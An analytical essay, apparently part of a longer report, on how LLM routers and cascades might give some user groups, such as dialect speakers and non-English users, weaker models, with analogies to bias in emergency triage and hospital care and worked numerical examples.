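In Stockholm's emergency departments, doctors choose their own next patient, mostly by urgency and time of arrival. They can see each patient's name, age and sex before they choose. They can't see education or country of birth, but a name may give a hint, much like a persona cue in a chat. Malmer, Fällman and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment*, linked 1.74 million visits from 2012 to 2016 with national data on education and birthplace. They compared waits before and after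 adjusting for urgency, type of complaint, hospital, crowding and time of day:

| Group | Compared with | Wait before adjusting | Wait after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 5% longer | 1% longer |
| Aged 60 to 79 | Aged 18 to 39 | 6% shorter | 8% longer |
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 18 to 39 | 12% shorter | 7% longer |
| Born outside the EU and Nordic countries | Born in Sweden | 9% longer | 6% longer |
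| Under 10 years of education | Over 12 years | 4% longer | 2% longer |

Older patients waited longer to see a doctor than young patients with equally urgent problems. The raw average obscures this because older patients tended to have more urgent problems and so saw a doctor sooner overall. Even an equal wait might have been too long for them, since in earlier work by the same research group, age predicted death among patients with the same urgency score.

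These gaps are a few minutes each. The reference patient, a young, well-educated man born in Sweden, waited about 81 minutes. A woman over 80 who was born outside the EU and had little schooling waited about 14 minutes longer. Waits differed far more between hospitals. Adjusted waits at the slowest of the seven departments were more than three times those at the fastest.

The adjustment for type of complaint was also rough, because about half of all visits fell under "other complaints". If people born abroad more often came with problems in that category that could safely wait, some of the 6% would reflect less urgent need.

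### What happens in the record

Once patients are admitted, researchers can track the attention they get through the electronic health record, which logs every action staff take in it. In *Differences in Health Professionals' Engagement With Electronic Health Records*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted these actions for about 243,000 inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Staff took more than 100 actions per hour of stay for the average patient. The researchers sorted patients into four groups by actions per hour and tested whether race or ethnicity predicted being in a group with more actions, adjusting for age, sex, illnesses, insurance and neighbourhood poverty.

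Their results are odds ratios, which are hard to picture. If a white patient has a 50% chance of being in the busier half, the results imply these chances for otherwise similar patients:

| Patient | Vanderbilt | Northwestern |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 50% |
| Black | 48% | 51% |
| Hispanic | 44% | 46% |
| Other (including Asian and Native American) | 40% | 45% |

Results from the two hospitals are consistent for Hispanic patients and the mixed "other" group but not for Black patients. Vanderbilt's overall gap between white patients and everyone else also shrank between 2018 and 2020. Patients from poorer neighbourhoods got slightly more activity at both hospitals, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that staff neglect patients with less standing.

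Counts of actions are hard to interpret because scanning a barcode on a drug counts as much as opening a patient's medication history. Fewer actions might mean less careful care, fewer drugs or a smoother recovery. Yan and colleagues also left out stays that ended in death, so we can't tell from the figures whether patients with fewer recorded actions were more likely to die.

Time spent in a patient's record may be a better measure of attention than clicks. Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, measured how long 79 senior doctors spent in the record for each of 35,187 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. The median was just under seven minutes. After adjustment for urgency, complaint and other factors, doctors spent about five seconds less on Black patients and four seconds less on Hispanic patients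 than on white patients. Neither difference was statistically significant. The urgency of the case could change the time by nearly three minutes.

This is good evidence against a large gap in those departments. It doesn't exclude a small one, since the margin of error for Black patients runs from one second more to ten seconds less. Ten seconds is about 2.5% of the median visit, more than the 1.9% that low-power patients lost in the military study. But it's doubtful whether a gap of five or ten seconds in record time would matter to anyone's health.

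Some patients could also be waiting longer for a bed, even if the hospital treats everyone equally once they reach one. The result wouldn't show this, because Iscoe and colleagues left out patients whom a senior doctor saw only at triage, and patients who give up and go home before seeing a doctor add nothing to the time doctors spend on records.

### When doctors are overloaded

Time pressure could make all of this worse, because a busy doctor has less time to correct a first impression. But overloaded doctors don't always do less. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied two years of visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They used each patient's complaint, vital signs and triage score to predict how demanding that patient would be. They measured a doctor's cognitive load by adding up the predicted demands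 of the doctor's other patients over the previous 90 minutes. They then compared each doctor's decisions at busy times with the same doctor's decisions about similar patients at quieter times.

Overloaded doctors ordered more tests, but less targeted ones. When their workload was in the highest fifth rather than the lowest, they ordered 19% more of the 25 most common tests and 16% fewer of the rarer tests, which tend to target a particular diagnosis. They also spent 23% less time editing the patient's notes. Their drug orders, which take less thought, didn't change.

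Doctors also admitted 28% more patients when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest tenth. The extra patients were healthier than the usual admissions, and the number who returned to the hospital within 30 days didn't change. Handel and colleagues think that doctors act more cautiously when they are less sure of a diagnosis. In a simulation, they kept the number of patients per doctor the same but balanced the easy and hard cases better, which reduced both tests and admissions.

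The study doesn't compare social groups, and it infers how much doctors think from the pattern of their orders. Still, it shows a problem with measuring effort by counting what doctors do, because relative value units and test counts can both rise when a doctor is thinking less. Some of the colonels' extra scans may have been defensive medicine rather than careful thought, but the colonels' lower risk of later admission suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

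Singh and Venkataramani looked at a much worse outcome in *Rationing by Race* (2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026). They used 107,000 admissions of Black and white patients to two large teaching hospitals in the south-eastern United States between 2015 and 2018, and measured how full the hospital was in the hour each patient arrived. In the fullest tenth of hours, patients occupied 91% to 95% of the beds.

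White patients were about as likely to die in hospital when hospitals were fullest as at other times. According to Singh and Venkataramani's appendix, the risk of death at the fullest times rose by 0.53 percentage points more for Black patients than for white patients. That is about five extra deaths per thousand Black patients who arrived at those times, in hospitals where about 17 patients per thousand died overall.

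This is a large effect if it is right, but the margin of error runs from about one to ten extra deaths per thousand. When Singh and Venkataramani split the data by hospital, the estimate was about seven per thousand at one and three at the other, and neither was significant at the 5% level on its own. They also tested the obvious alternative explanation, that sicker Black patients arrived when the hospitals were full. They found no sign that differences between Black and white patients in age, insurance or several measures of existing illness changed at the fullest times.

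Longer waits may be part of the reason. Singh and Venkataramani found that Black patients waited about an hour longer for a ward bed than similar white patients. The average wait was five and a half hours. The gap may have grown by another 20 minutes or so at the most crowded times. Sicker Black patients also waited longer than healthier white patients at almost every level of crowding.

They also looked for differences in effort, using the short note that staff write about why a patient has come in. Their index combines the note's length, average word length, emotional tone, subjectivity and number of adjectives. Notes about Black patients scored lower, and the gap seemed to widen when the hospital was full, mainly because the notes became more subjective. This is a very indirect measure of effort, since a good doctor in a hurry can write an adequate note with no adjectives.

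### Can the triage score be trusted?

Triage scores are a hospital's closest equivalent to an explicit importance estimate. In their 2024 draft, Singh and Venkataramani compared these scores with an index that uses 30 chronic conditions to predict death. Staff could see the diagnoses in the record but not the index, and adding up the diagnoses takes time. At the same level of illness, Black patients got lower urgency scores than white patients. They also reported that this mismatch grew as the hospitals filled up.

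The second finding didn't survive. In the appendix to the published version, Singh and Venkataramani could find no racial shift in triage scores when the hospitals were full. Here are their estimates for patients with more chronic illness who came in through the emergency department, with scores running from 1 to 5 and 5 the most urgent:

| | Usual times | Fullest times |
|---|---|---|
| Triage score, white patients | 3.79 | 3.78 |
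| Triage score, Black patients | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Deaths in hospital, white patients | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Deaths in hospital, Black patients | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The rise from 2.3% to 3.3% is statistically uncertain in this smaller group. But if more of these patients did die at the most crowded times, the scores didn't reflect it, so something other than the score probably changed.

The scores also reflected little of anyone's chronic illness. White patients with less chronic illness averaged 3.68 at usual times, only 0.11 below those with more. This is partly appropriate, because triage ranks patients by how urgent their current problem is, and an otherwise healthy person with a burst appendix can't wait. But a chronically ill person with a vague complaint could get much the same score as a healthy person with the same complaint.

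In their waiting-time studies, Sangal and colleagues and Malmer and colleagues both treat patients with the same urgency score as equally urgent. If triage staff underestimate the urgency of some group, those patients are placed further back in the queue, and comparing patients with equal scores misses that delay. Sangal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black patients got lower urgency scores, so their 5% gap for Black patients could be an underestimate. Similarly, an auditor of an AI system who compares only messages that a router scored as equally important will miss any unfairness in the scores.

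### What carries over to AI

Both a triage nurse and a router must estimate importance before anyone has examined the case properly, and the router usually has less information. A nurse can take a patient's blood pressure and see that their face is grey, while a router may have only the tenant's casual message and perhaps an account name. If clinicians pass over some groups more often even when they can see the patient, the router's lack of information is unlikely to protect the tenant.

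A router won't necessarily make the same errors. A captain may defer to a colonel out of habit, respect or worry about a career, and the last of these doesn't apply to software. But a language model learns from text that people wrote and often from answers that people rated, and it could learn from these to treat signs of status as signs of importance. The retirement result is relevant because it helps separate respect for status from fear of a colonel's authority. If doctors only feared that authority, there would be little reason to expect the same errors from a chatbot, since its users have no such authority over it. Respect for status is more likely to show in how people write to each other, where a model could pick it up.

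Companies can also build in deference deliberately. Schwab and Singh quote a *New York Times* report on an emergency department at NYU, where one patient's chart in 2020 carried the note "Major trustee, please prioritize." The gateway rule that sends a "premium" customer's hard questions to the best model is similar, though the customer has openly paid for the better service.

A hospital can't find another experienced doctor at three in the morning, so an extra ten minutes for the colonel has to come from another patient's time. But an AI provider can buy more computing power. It can pay a few extra cents to use a stronger model for the tenant without reducing the effort it gives a programmer.

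An AI provider has only a fixed number of chips at any given hour, and OpenAI has let free users' limits vary with the state of its systems. A company that sets a fixed budget for its strongest model also creates a queue, so extra effort for one user leaves less for others. But AI companies often choose how severe the shortage is, whereas shortages in hospitals are mostly physical.

In both settings, patients usually can't tell that they are getting less attention. Someone in a waiting room may see a later arrival go in first but doesn't know that person's urgency score, and a private can't know that a colonel down the hall is distracting the doctor. Still, a nurse may notice if a patient gets worse in the waiting room. When a tenant reads a thin answer from an AI assistant and closes the app, the provider can't see what happens next and may count the short conversation as a success.

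A model can also do something roughly like what the doctors did when they ordered common tests instead of thinking. It can search the web six times or reason for pages without getting any closer to the tenant's local rules. Counting its words or searches would then have the same weakness as counting a doctor's scans.

Clinicians also vary. Black patients had slightly quieter records than white patients at Vanderbilt but not at Northwestern, and a patient who sees a hurried doctor at one visit may see a careful one at the next. A single router can apply the same mistaken rule to millions of people, and may well apply it again when they retry. That uniformity also makes a mistake easier to correct, because a company can change one rule overnight, while changing how clinicians work could mean retraining thousands of doctors.

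Unequal effort is easier to detect in an AI system than in clinicians. Schwab and Singh needed 1.5 million visits and a military hierarchy because no patient can go through the same emergency visit twice, treated once by a captain and once by a lieutenant colonel. A paired audit of an AI system does almost exactly that, and a researcher can repeat both versions of a request a thousand times to average out the randomness in the answers.

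## How can a system blind to social group serve one group worse?

Bifrost's keyword score has no entry for a user's race, nationality or schooling. It can still treat groups differently, because wording, spelling and subject matter vary with who is writing. Moslem and Kelleher warn about this in routers that save money by preferring small models. If the requests that small models handle badly come more often from speakers of less common languages or people with unusual writing styles, answers could become unequal "without any individual decision reflecting that intent".

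This is a warning about what could happen, and measurements of real routers come later. It could happen in several quite different ways, which simple arithmetic helps to tell apart.

### Scores that come out too low

Suppose need follows the same normal (bell-shaped) curve in two groups of users, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A router estimates the need behind each request and escalates every request that scores above 0.5. If its estimates are correct, it escalates 30.9% of each group's requests, the share of the curve above 0.5.

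Suppose the second group's scores are 0.3 too low, perhaps because its members seldom use phrases like "explain why". The router then escalates their requests only if the true need is above 0.8, so it escalates 21.2% of them.

Suppose also that escalation raises the chance of a good answer from 60% to 80% for every request, so needs differ only because the stakes differ. The first group then gets good answers 66.2% of the time and the second group 64.2%. The gap, calculated before rounding, is 1.9 percentage points, which a company could easily overlook or attribute to chance.

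But the loss falls unevenly within the second group. The error makes no difference to about 90% of the group's requests. In the other 9.7%, the need is above the bar but the router wrongly withholds the stronger model, so each of those users loses 20 points. The average gap is only 1.9 points because so few requests are affected.

All of these users have needs between 0.5 and 0.8, so a constant error harms borderline cases while the neediest people are still escalated. The error removes a larger share of escalations when the strongest model is scarce. With the bar at 2, a correct score would escalate 2.3% of requests, and a score that is 0.3 too low would escalate 1.1%. The second group would lose more than half of its escalations, but the gap in average accuracy would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

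### Scores that are noisy

A router can also be right about a group on average but bad at telling its members' requests apart. Designers usually train a router on a fixed sample of requests, and Moslem and Kelleher report that its accuracy can fall when real requests differ from that sample. They also found that few of the methods they surveyed had been tested for this. A router could therefore be worse at telling requests apart when they are in a dialect that is rare in its training sample.

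Suppose each reading of the second group's need is the true need plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the needs do. Only half of the variation in the readings reflects need. The best guess is halfway between the reading and the average, because a high reading is probably partly error. A classifier that learns to keep its average error small will do something similar, guessing close to the average when a message contains little evidence of need. It can do this without knowing the writer's group.

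To score above 0.5 after this halving, a request needs a reading above 1. That happens for 24.0% of the second group's requests. Here is how the two faults compare:

| | Escalated | Above the bar but held back | Escalated but below the bar | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 30.9% | 0% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Score 0.3 too low | 21.2% | 9.7% | 0% | 64.2% |
| Noisy score | 24.0% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 64.8% |

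The noisy score holds back nearly half of the people who should get the stronger model, more than a score that is always 0.3 too low, even though it looks like the milder fault by escalation rate or average accuracy. Some of the people it holds back have very serious needs. It has a 16% chance of missing someone with a need of 2, which is greater than about 97% of people's, while the score that is always 0.3 too low would never miss that person.

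The noisy score also escalates 7.2% of requests unnecessarily, which wastes a few cents each time. Moslem and Kelleher point out that these errors have unequal consequences, yet most routing methods combine error and cost into a single number. A router that wastes money can therefore receive the same number as one that gives people wrong answers.

Noise doesn't always reduce a group's share of effort. If we lower the bar to −0.5, the router escalates 69.1% of requests from the group it reads well and 76.0% from the group it reads badly. Halving the readings pulls every guess towards 0, and 0 is now above the bar. When the bar is high, a request has to stand out to get more effort, which is difficult if the router can't make much sense of it. When the bar is low, a request gets more effort unless something marks it as minor, and a message that the router can't read gets through by default.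 (Even then, the router wrongly holds back 7.2% of the group's requests.)

Which group gets less effort also depends on how the router handles uncertainty. If it took the noisy readings at face value, it would escalate 36.2% of the second group's requests at the original bar of 0.5, more than the first group's 30.9%. So without knowing the bar and how the router handles uncertainty, we can't predict whether the tenant's halting message would get less effort than the formal one. Even equal escalation rates wouldn't show that the same proportion of people in need had their requests escalated in each group.

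### Predicting the wrong thing

An accurate score can also serve one group worse if it predicts something other than need. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

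Sicker patients cost more on average, but patients run up costs only when they get care. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper that revisits the case, unequal access made white patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so they had higher costs. The extra-help programmes had limited places, so an underestimate could keep a patient out.

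Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

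To the patient, this looks like a score that came out too low, but the fault was in the choice to predict costs. More data or a better classifier wouldn't have fixed it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its accuracy for each group would have found nothing wrong.

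The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other hospitals, let alone to chatbots. The reasoning carries over more easily, because AI providers can't observe need directly either. They can observe clicks, return visits and spending.

Each of these could make a router misjudge the tenant's need. If it learns to escalate the kinds of request where users often click "try again", it will learn most from people who know that a second attempt might be better. If it learns to escalate requests where a better answer makes users more likely to return next month, it may favour programmers, who have new questions every day, over a tenant who has one legal emergency and then no reason to come back. Spending is the closest match to hospital costs, since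 a tenant two months behind on rent has little to spend however great the need.

Companies disclose little about what their routers learn to predict, so it's hard to say how often this happens, but published methods do use substitutes for need. Moslem and Kelleher describe a router, MixLLM, that adjusts after deployment using yes-or-no feedback from users. They also describe work that treats preference votes, like those used to train RouteLLM, as plentiful but biased compared with scarcer, more reliable labels. A vote records only which answer someone liked, and the tenant might well have liked the friendly answer about talking to the landlord.

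### Deciding what isn't worth reading

So far, the router has read every request equally closely. But careful reading also takes compute, and a quick first assessment can determine whether the router reads a request carefully at all.

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (*Attention Discrimination*, 2016) studied discrimination by people who choose tenants and employees. In their theory, the person choosing first sees a cue such as a name, then decides whether to read more about the applicant, and finally accepts or rejects them. Reading more is worthwhile only if it might change the decision.

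The value of reading can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that applicants' quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, that reading reveals an applicant's quality exactly, and that *d* is the distance between the group's average and the bar for acceptance. Then

value of reading = φ(*d*) − *d* × (1 − Φ(*d*))

where φ(*d*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *d* and Φ(*d*) is the share of the curve below *d*. If the bar is 0.5 above a group's average, reading an application is worth 0.20. If the bar is 1.0 above the average, it is worth only 0.08. An employer for whom reading costs 0.10 will therefore read applications from the first group and discard the second group's unopened, even though some people in the second group are above the bar.

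When most applicants succeed, the order reverses. If one group's average is 1.0 above the bar and another's is 0.5 above it, reading an application is worth 0.08 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. The decision-maker will accept applicants from the favoured group without reading their applications and check the other group's carefully.

Bartoš and colleagues' 2014 working paper describes how they tested this in the Czech Republic. They answered advertisements for flats and jobs under three invented applicants' names: Jiří Hájek, a typical Czech name; Phan Quyet Nguyen, a Vietnamese one; and Gejza Horváth, which most people in a pre-test took to be Roma. Each email linked to a page about the applicant, and the link carried a hidden number that showed whether the recipient had opened it. The results come from 762 flats and 274 jobs:

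| | Czech name | Asian name | Roma name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords who opened the page | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| Landlords who responded positively | 72% | 49% | 49% |
| Employers who opened the CV | 63% | 47% | 66% |
| Employers who offered an interview | 14% | 5% | 8% |

Landlords, who respond positively to most applicants, looked more closely at those with minority names, while employers, who reject most applicants, looked less closely at the one with the Asian name. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but the landlords' extra interest was statistically clear only for the Roma name, not the Asian one. Employers also opened the Roma applicant's CV about as often as the Czech applicant's, although they interviewed him less. This result for employers doesn't fit the theory well, though it comes from only 77 applications.

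Bartoš and colleagues think it unlikely that landlords were simply curious about people unlike themselves, partly because the gap was largest for the applicant's job, which matters for paying the rent. Having a page to read also helped minority applicants somewhat. Landlords responded positively to 49% of them when the email linked to a page, compared with 41% in a separate set of emails with no link.

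Landlords and employers could see a name, so they weren't blind to social group. But the theory applies to any early cue that lowers expectations. In a German experiment with Turkish and German names, employers also paid less attention to applicants who said in their email that they were unemployed.

An assistant can face a similar decision if it makes a quick first guess about a request and then chooses whether to investigate further, for example by asking which city the tenant lives in. A router that sends few requests to its best model is in the employer's position. If bare grammar makes the tenant's message look minor at first, a second look may not seem worth the effort, and the system will miss whatever it would have shown.

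A landlord who reads more about an applicant, though, is vetting that applicant and may find a reason to say no, while the extra work an assistant puts into a question is usually part of the service.

The theory also implies that applicants from a disadvantaged group do better if the reader learns their group only after deciding how closely to read. Bartoš and colleagues didn't test this. An assistant could quite easily hide a user's name from its router, but hiding the tenant's register would be harder because it runs throughout the message.

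### Users who give up

Many routers keep learning from use after release, which could correct these mistakes if users' reactions showed which answers were bad. But people who give up leave little feedback for the router to learn from.

*Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (Bae, Son and Lee, 2026) proposes a router that learns from what users do after an answer, because they seldom give ratings and asking for them interrupts the conversation. If a user sends the question again, the router counts the answer as a failure. Otherwise, the request leaves the queue and counts as a success, even if the user got a useless answer and closed the app.

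In the earlier example, two groups each get 20 poor answers per 100 questions, but people in the first group retry after half of them and people in the second after only a tenth. The router therefore records a success rate of 90% for the first group and 98% for the second, although the true rate is 80% for both. The router has no group labels, but it learns from the content of messages, so it can learn different rates for different ways of writing.

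The router would naturally treat the second group's requests as easy enough for a cheaper model. Suppose that model gives the group 30 poor answers per 100, ten more than before. If a tenth of the people who get them still ask again, the group's recorded success rate falls from 98% to 97%, which remains higher than the first group's.

Trying other models doesn't solve this. Bae and colleagues' router sometimes tests models in rotation on new requests, less often over time, so that it doesn't settle too early on a bad choice. This helps when a company has never tried its strong model on some kind of message. But if users leave silently after both good and bad answers, the extra trials produce the same misleading successes.

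The same router mostly gives priority to requests it predicts it can satisfy, which keeps the queue short. Users whose questions often fail, and who do complain, could therefore get a better choice of model but wait longer for an answer.

Moslem and Kelleher warn more generally that routers that adapt to feedback can make early biases harder to remove. The retry example shows how that could happen even if the router's first version treated both groups equally.

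### The provider's best router and the user's

The problems described so far could be honest mistakes by a company that wants to give each request the effort it needs. But a company may have a reason not to want that. According to Moslem and Kelleher's survey, *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) shows that the best routing policy for the provider need not be the best for the user, even if the router makes no errors.

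Mahmood treats routing as a game between one provider and one user. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model, which is slower and more expensive but succeeds more often. The provider announces how it will route, and the user then decides whether to keep trying after a failed answer or give up. Each attempt costs the provider money and takes up the user's time. If the user gives up, they might cancel, so the provider loses *P* in expected future revenue.

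Here is an example with invented numbers that satisfy Mahmood's conditions. The user thinks a good answer is worth a minute of waiting:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Wait per attempt | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 4 cents |

An attempt with the standard model takes 20 seconds but is worth only 12 seconds to the user on average (20% of a minute), so a user who gets that model will give up after one failure. An attempt with the reasoning model takes 30 seconds and is worth 54, so the user would prefer that model and keep trying until it succeeds.

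The provider expects to pay 4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 4.4 cents if it uses the reasoning model until the question is solved. If it uses the standard model once, it pays 1 cent and has an 80% chance of losing *P*. The standard model is therefore cheaper whenever *P* is below about 4.3 cents, even though it costs more per solved question, at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 cents. In that case, the provider will choose the standard model knowing that four out of five users will leave without an answer.

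This calculation doesn't use social group, but *P* can differ a lot between users. A 1% chance of losing an $8 monthly payment is an expected loss of 8 cents, so this provider would give a subscriber the reasoning model. If a free user's departure would cost it 2 cents in advertising revenue, that user would get the standard model for the same question. *P* is also lower for people who are unlikely to leave because they have nowhere else to ask.

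Mahmood finds a more extreme conflict when both models are worth the user's wait but *P* is below the provider's lowest cost per solved question. A provider can then save money by slowing its models until users stop trying. With a fixed subscription price, this works like a hidden price rise.

This theory covers one user and two models, and it isn't evidence that any company behaves this way. It assumes, among other things, that users know the routing policy and can tell when an answer has failed, but the tenant can't be sure of either. A user who mistakes an inadequate answer for a good one has no reason to cancel, so the provider may lose almost nothing by giving it.

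## Do routers send some users to weaker models?

The tenant's formal message has 29 words and the casual one has 18. A router that treats short messages as easy might send the casual one to a weaker model, although the request is the same. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) measured how often this happens by building simple routers and giving them the same content in different kinds of English.

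Each router used a single measure of complexity: the text's length, how deeply its phrases were nested, or one of two readability scores, Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning fog. Koul scored a set of standard English texts on each measure and divided the scores into thirds. A new text went to the weakest of three tiers if its score fell in the bottom third, and to the strongest if it fell in the top third.

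### What happens when length decides

Most of the texts were sentences by people learning English, each paired with a corrected version. Koul also took 300 questions from Natural Questions, a research collection of real search queries, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in African American English and Indian English. After an AI model had checked that the rewritten versions still asked the same thing, 279 questions remained. Here is how the length router treated each text compared with its standard English version:

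| Text | Pairs | Weaker tier | Same tier | Stronger tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' sentences | 37,704 | 1,272 (3.4%) | 35,958 (95.4%) | 474 (1.3%) |
| Native speakers' sentences | 988 | 20 (2.0%) | 961 (97.3%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| Questions in African American English | 279 | 68 (24%) | 169 (61%) | 42 (15%) |
| Questions in Indian English | 279 | 101 (36%) | 144 (52%) | 34 (12%) |

In every row, more texts moved down than up, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. But over 95% of the learners' sentences didn't move.

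Koul included native speakers' sentences as a control. Both these and the learners' sentences moved down almost three times as often as up. Correcting a sentence seems to lengthen it more often than it shortens it, whoever wrote it, so some of the learners' result may come from correctors' habits rather than from anything special about learners' English.

The main cause is that the router treats shorter text as easier. African American English can drop auxiliary verbs, so "when did X air" becomes "when X air", and second-language writers often leave out articles and prepositions.

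A much larger share of the questions than of the learners' sentences changed tier, probably because the questions are short and nearly the same length. This puts the boundaries between tiers so close together that losing one word can move a question into another tier. Real requests to an assistant range from "hi" to pages of code, so the boundaries would be further apart and a missing word would change the tier less often. Koul accepts that the percentages depend on the mix of requests and stands by only the direction and cause of the effect.

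Koul calls length the most common routing signal, but real products may give it little weight. Under Bifrost's rule, length alone can't move a message out of the lowest tier, so a few missing words would rarely change the outcome.

### Measures that push the other way

The other three measures moved learners' sentences up more often than down. With Flesch-Kincaid, 1,147 went to a weaker tier and 2,194 to a stronger one. The formula makes it fairly easy to see why:

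grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Koul attributes the reversal to learners' errors and missing punctuation. The tenant's casual message has three sentences averaging six words. Without the full stops, it would be one 18-word sentence. That would raise its grade by almost five school years and cause the router to classify it as sophisticated prose.

Flesch-Kincaid also moved more of the Indian English questions up (51) than down (11). Punctuation is a less likely explanation there, because each item is a single question. Dropping short words may be enough to explain the shift. For example, removing a one-syllable word from an eight-word question with eleven syllables lowers the formula's first term by 0.39 but raises the second by 0.63, because the remaining words are longer on average.

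On the 279 questions, grammatical depth and Gunning fog showed no clear effect in either direction. Whether the tenant's halting English counts against them therefore depends on which measure the router's builder chose. A router that combines several measures could partly cancel out the errors.

### Separating the router's harm from the model's

Moving to a weaker tier matters only if the answers get worse. To find out, Koul had three models answer all 279 questions in each variety, and marked an answer correct if it contained the known fact. Write *A*(*v*, *t*) for the accuracy on questions in variety *v* at tier *t*. Two different faults can then lower a dialect speaker's accuracy:

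model bias = *A*(standard, *t*) − *A*(dialect, *t*)

routing harm = *A*(dialect, tier of the standard version) − *A*(dialect, tier of the dialect version)

Model bias is the difference in answer quality between the dialect and standard wordings of a question when both go to the same model tier. Routing harm is the difference in answer quality for the dialect wording alone, between the tier it was sent to and the tier the standard wording would have been sent to.

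| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Claude Opus, the strongest model, also had the largest gaps. It answered 22 fewer questions correctly in African American English than in standard English, and 33 fewer in Indian English. Both differences are statistically significant, as is the 8B model's gap for Indian English. The smallest model answered so few questions correctly in any variety that its scores could not differ much.

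The Claude result is hard to apply to current models. Koul gives no version number for "Claude Opus" and cites only a 2024 model card, so the model could be more than two years older than some of its successors. The model that checked the meaning of the rewritten questions is also called "Claude Opus", although Koul writes that it wasn't one of the routed models. A program produced the dialect questions by rule, so some may be odder than anything a real speaker would type.

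Koul found no significant harm from routing. Accuracy on African American English questions was 43.0% at the tiers assigned by their own length and 42.3% at the tiers assigned to their standard versions. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%.

This null result rests on very few questions. Koul describes it as a comparison of the questions that moved down, which would be 68 in African American English and 101 in Indian English. But the percentages don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 68 or 101. They do match counts out of all 279 questions: 120 correct against 118, and 95 against 97. If Koul calculated them that way, the comparison also includes questions that moved up and the majority, which stayed in the same tier and couldn't show any effect.

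Only answers that were right at one tier and wrong at the other can show whether routing caused harm. For African American English, the reported *p*-value of 0.80 is consistent with just 16 such answers, nine better and seven worse after routing. For Indian English, there were probably just under 40.

The accuracy table allows a rough estimate of how much harm to expect from routing. In African American English, 26 more questions moved down than up. If each moved by one tier, which lowers accuracy by about 17 points on average, the group should lose about four correct answers out of 279. The same calculation for Indian English gives a loss of about ten. Koul observed a gain of two and a loss of two, but so few answers changed that chance alone could hide losses of four or ten. The result is therefore consistent with no harm from routing, but also with harm as large as these estimates.

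Even those expected losses are well below the 22 and 33 answers that Claude Opus lost to model bias, so Koul is probably right that model bias harmed each group more overall. But routing can harm a particular user more. When a question from a speaker of African American English goes to the 8B model instead of Claude Opus, the chance of a correct answer falls from 52% to 32%, a loss of 20 points, compared with about 8 from Claude's own bias.

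The lowest tier could be the user's own phone. Koul ran the 1B model on a Samsung Galaxy S25+, where its answers matched those of the server's copy on 37 of 40 questions. It got seven of the 40 right.

### When the small model's confidence decides

A cascade can use the small model's confidence in its answer to decide whether to escalate to a larger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested whether this method works equally well in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

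They used three multiple-choice tests, on reading comprehension, academic knowledge and sorting texts by topic, with matching questions in all four languages. They also used three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), each with a small model and a larger one. For each question, the router calculates the small model's confidence margin

*m* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to its favourite answer and *p*₂ is the probability it gives to its second choice. If a model puts 45% on A and 40% on B, the margin is 0.05. If it puts 90% on A and 5% on B, the margin is 0.85. The router ranks the questions in all four languages together and escalates those with the smallest margins until it has used up its budget, which in the main comparison was half of all questions.

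The languages got unequal shares of that half. With Gemma 3 on the topic test, the highest and lowest escalation rates among languages differed by only 3.43 percentage points. With Qwen3 on reading comprehension, they differed by 30.33 points, with the router escalating 58.7% of Hindi questions and 28.3% of English ones.

English got the fewest escalations in five of the nine combinations of test and model family, even though models usually learn from more English than any other language. Bangla got the fewest in three and Urdu in one.

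Hossen and colleagues compared this with a router that gives every language the same quota and escalates the least confident questions within each one. The table averages their results over all nine combinations. The first column, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how many points each language would gain if the larger model answered everything:

| Language | Gain from larger model | Share escalated, joint ranking | Accuracy, joint ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
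|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.5 | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 19.7 | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 18.9 | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 20.9 | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

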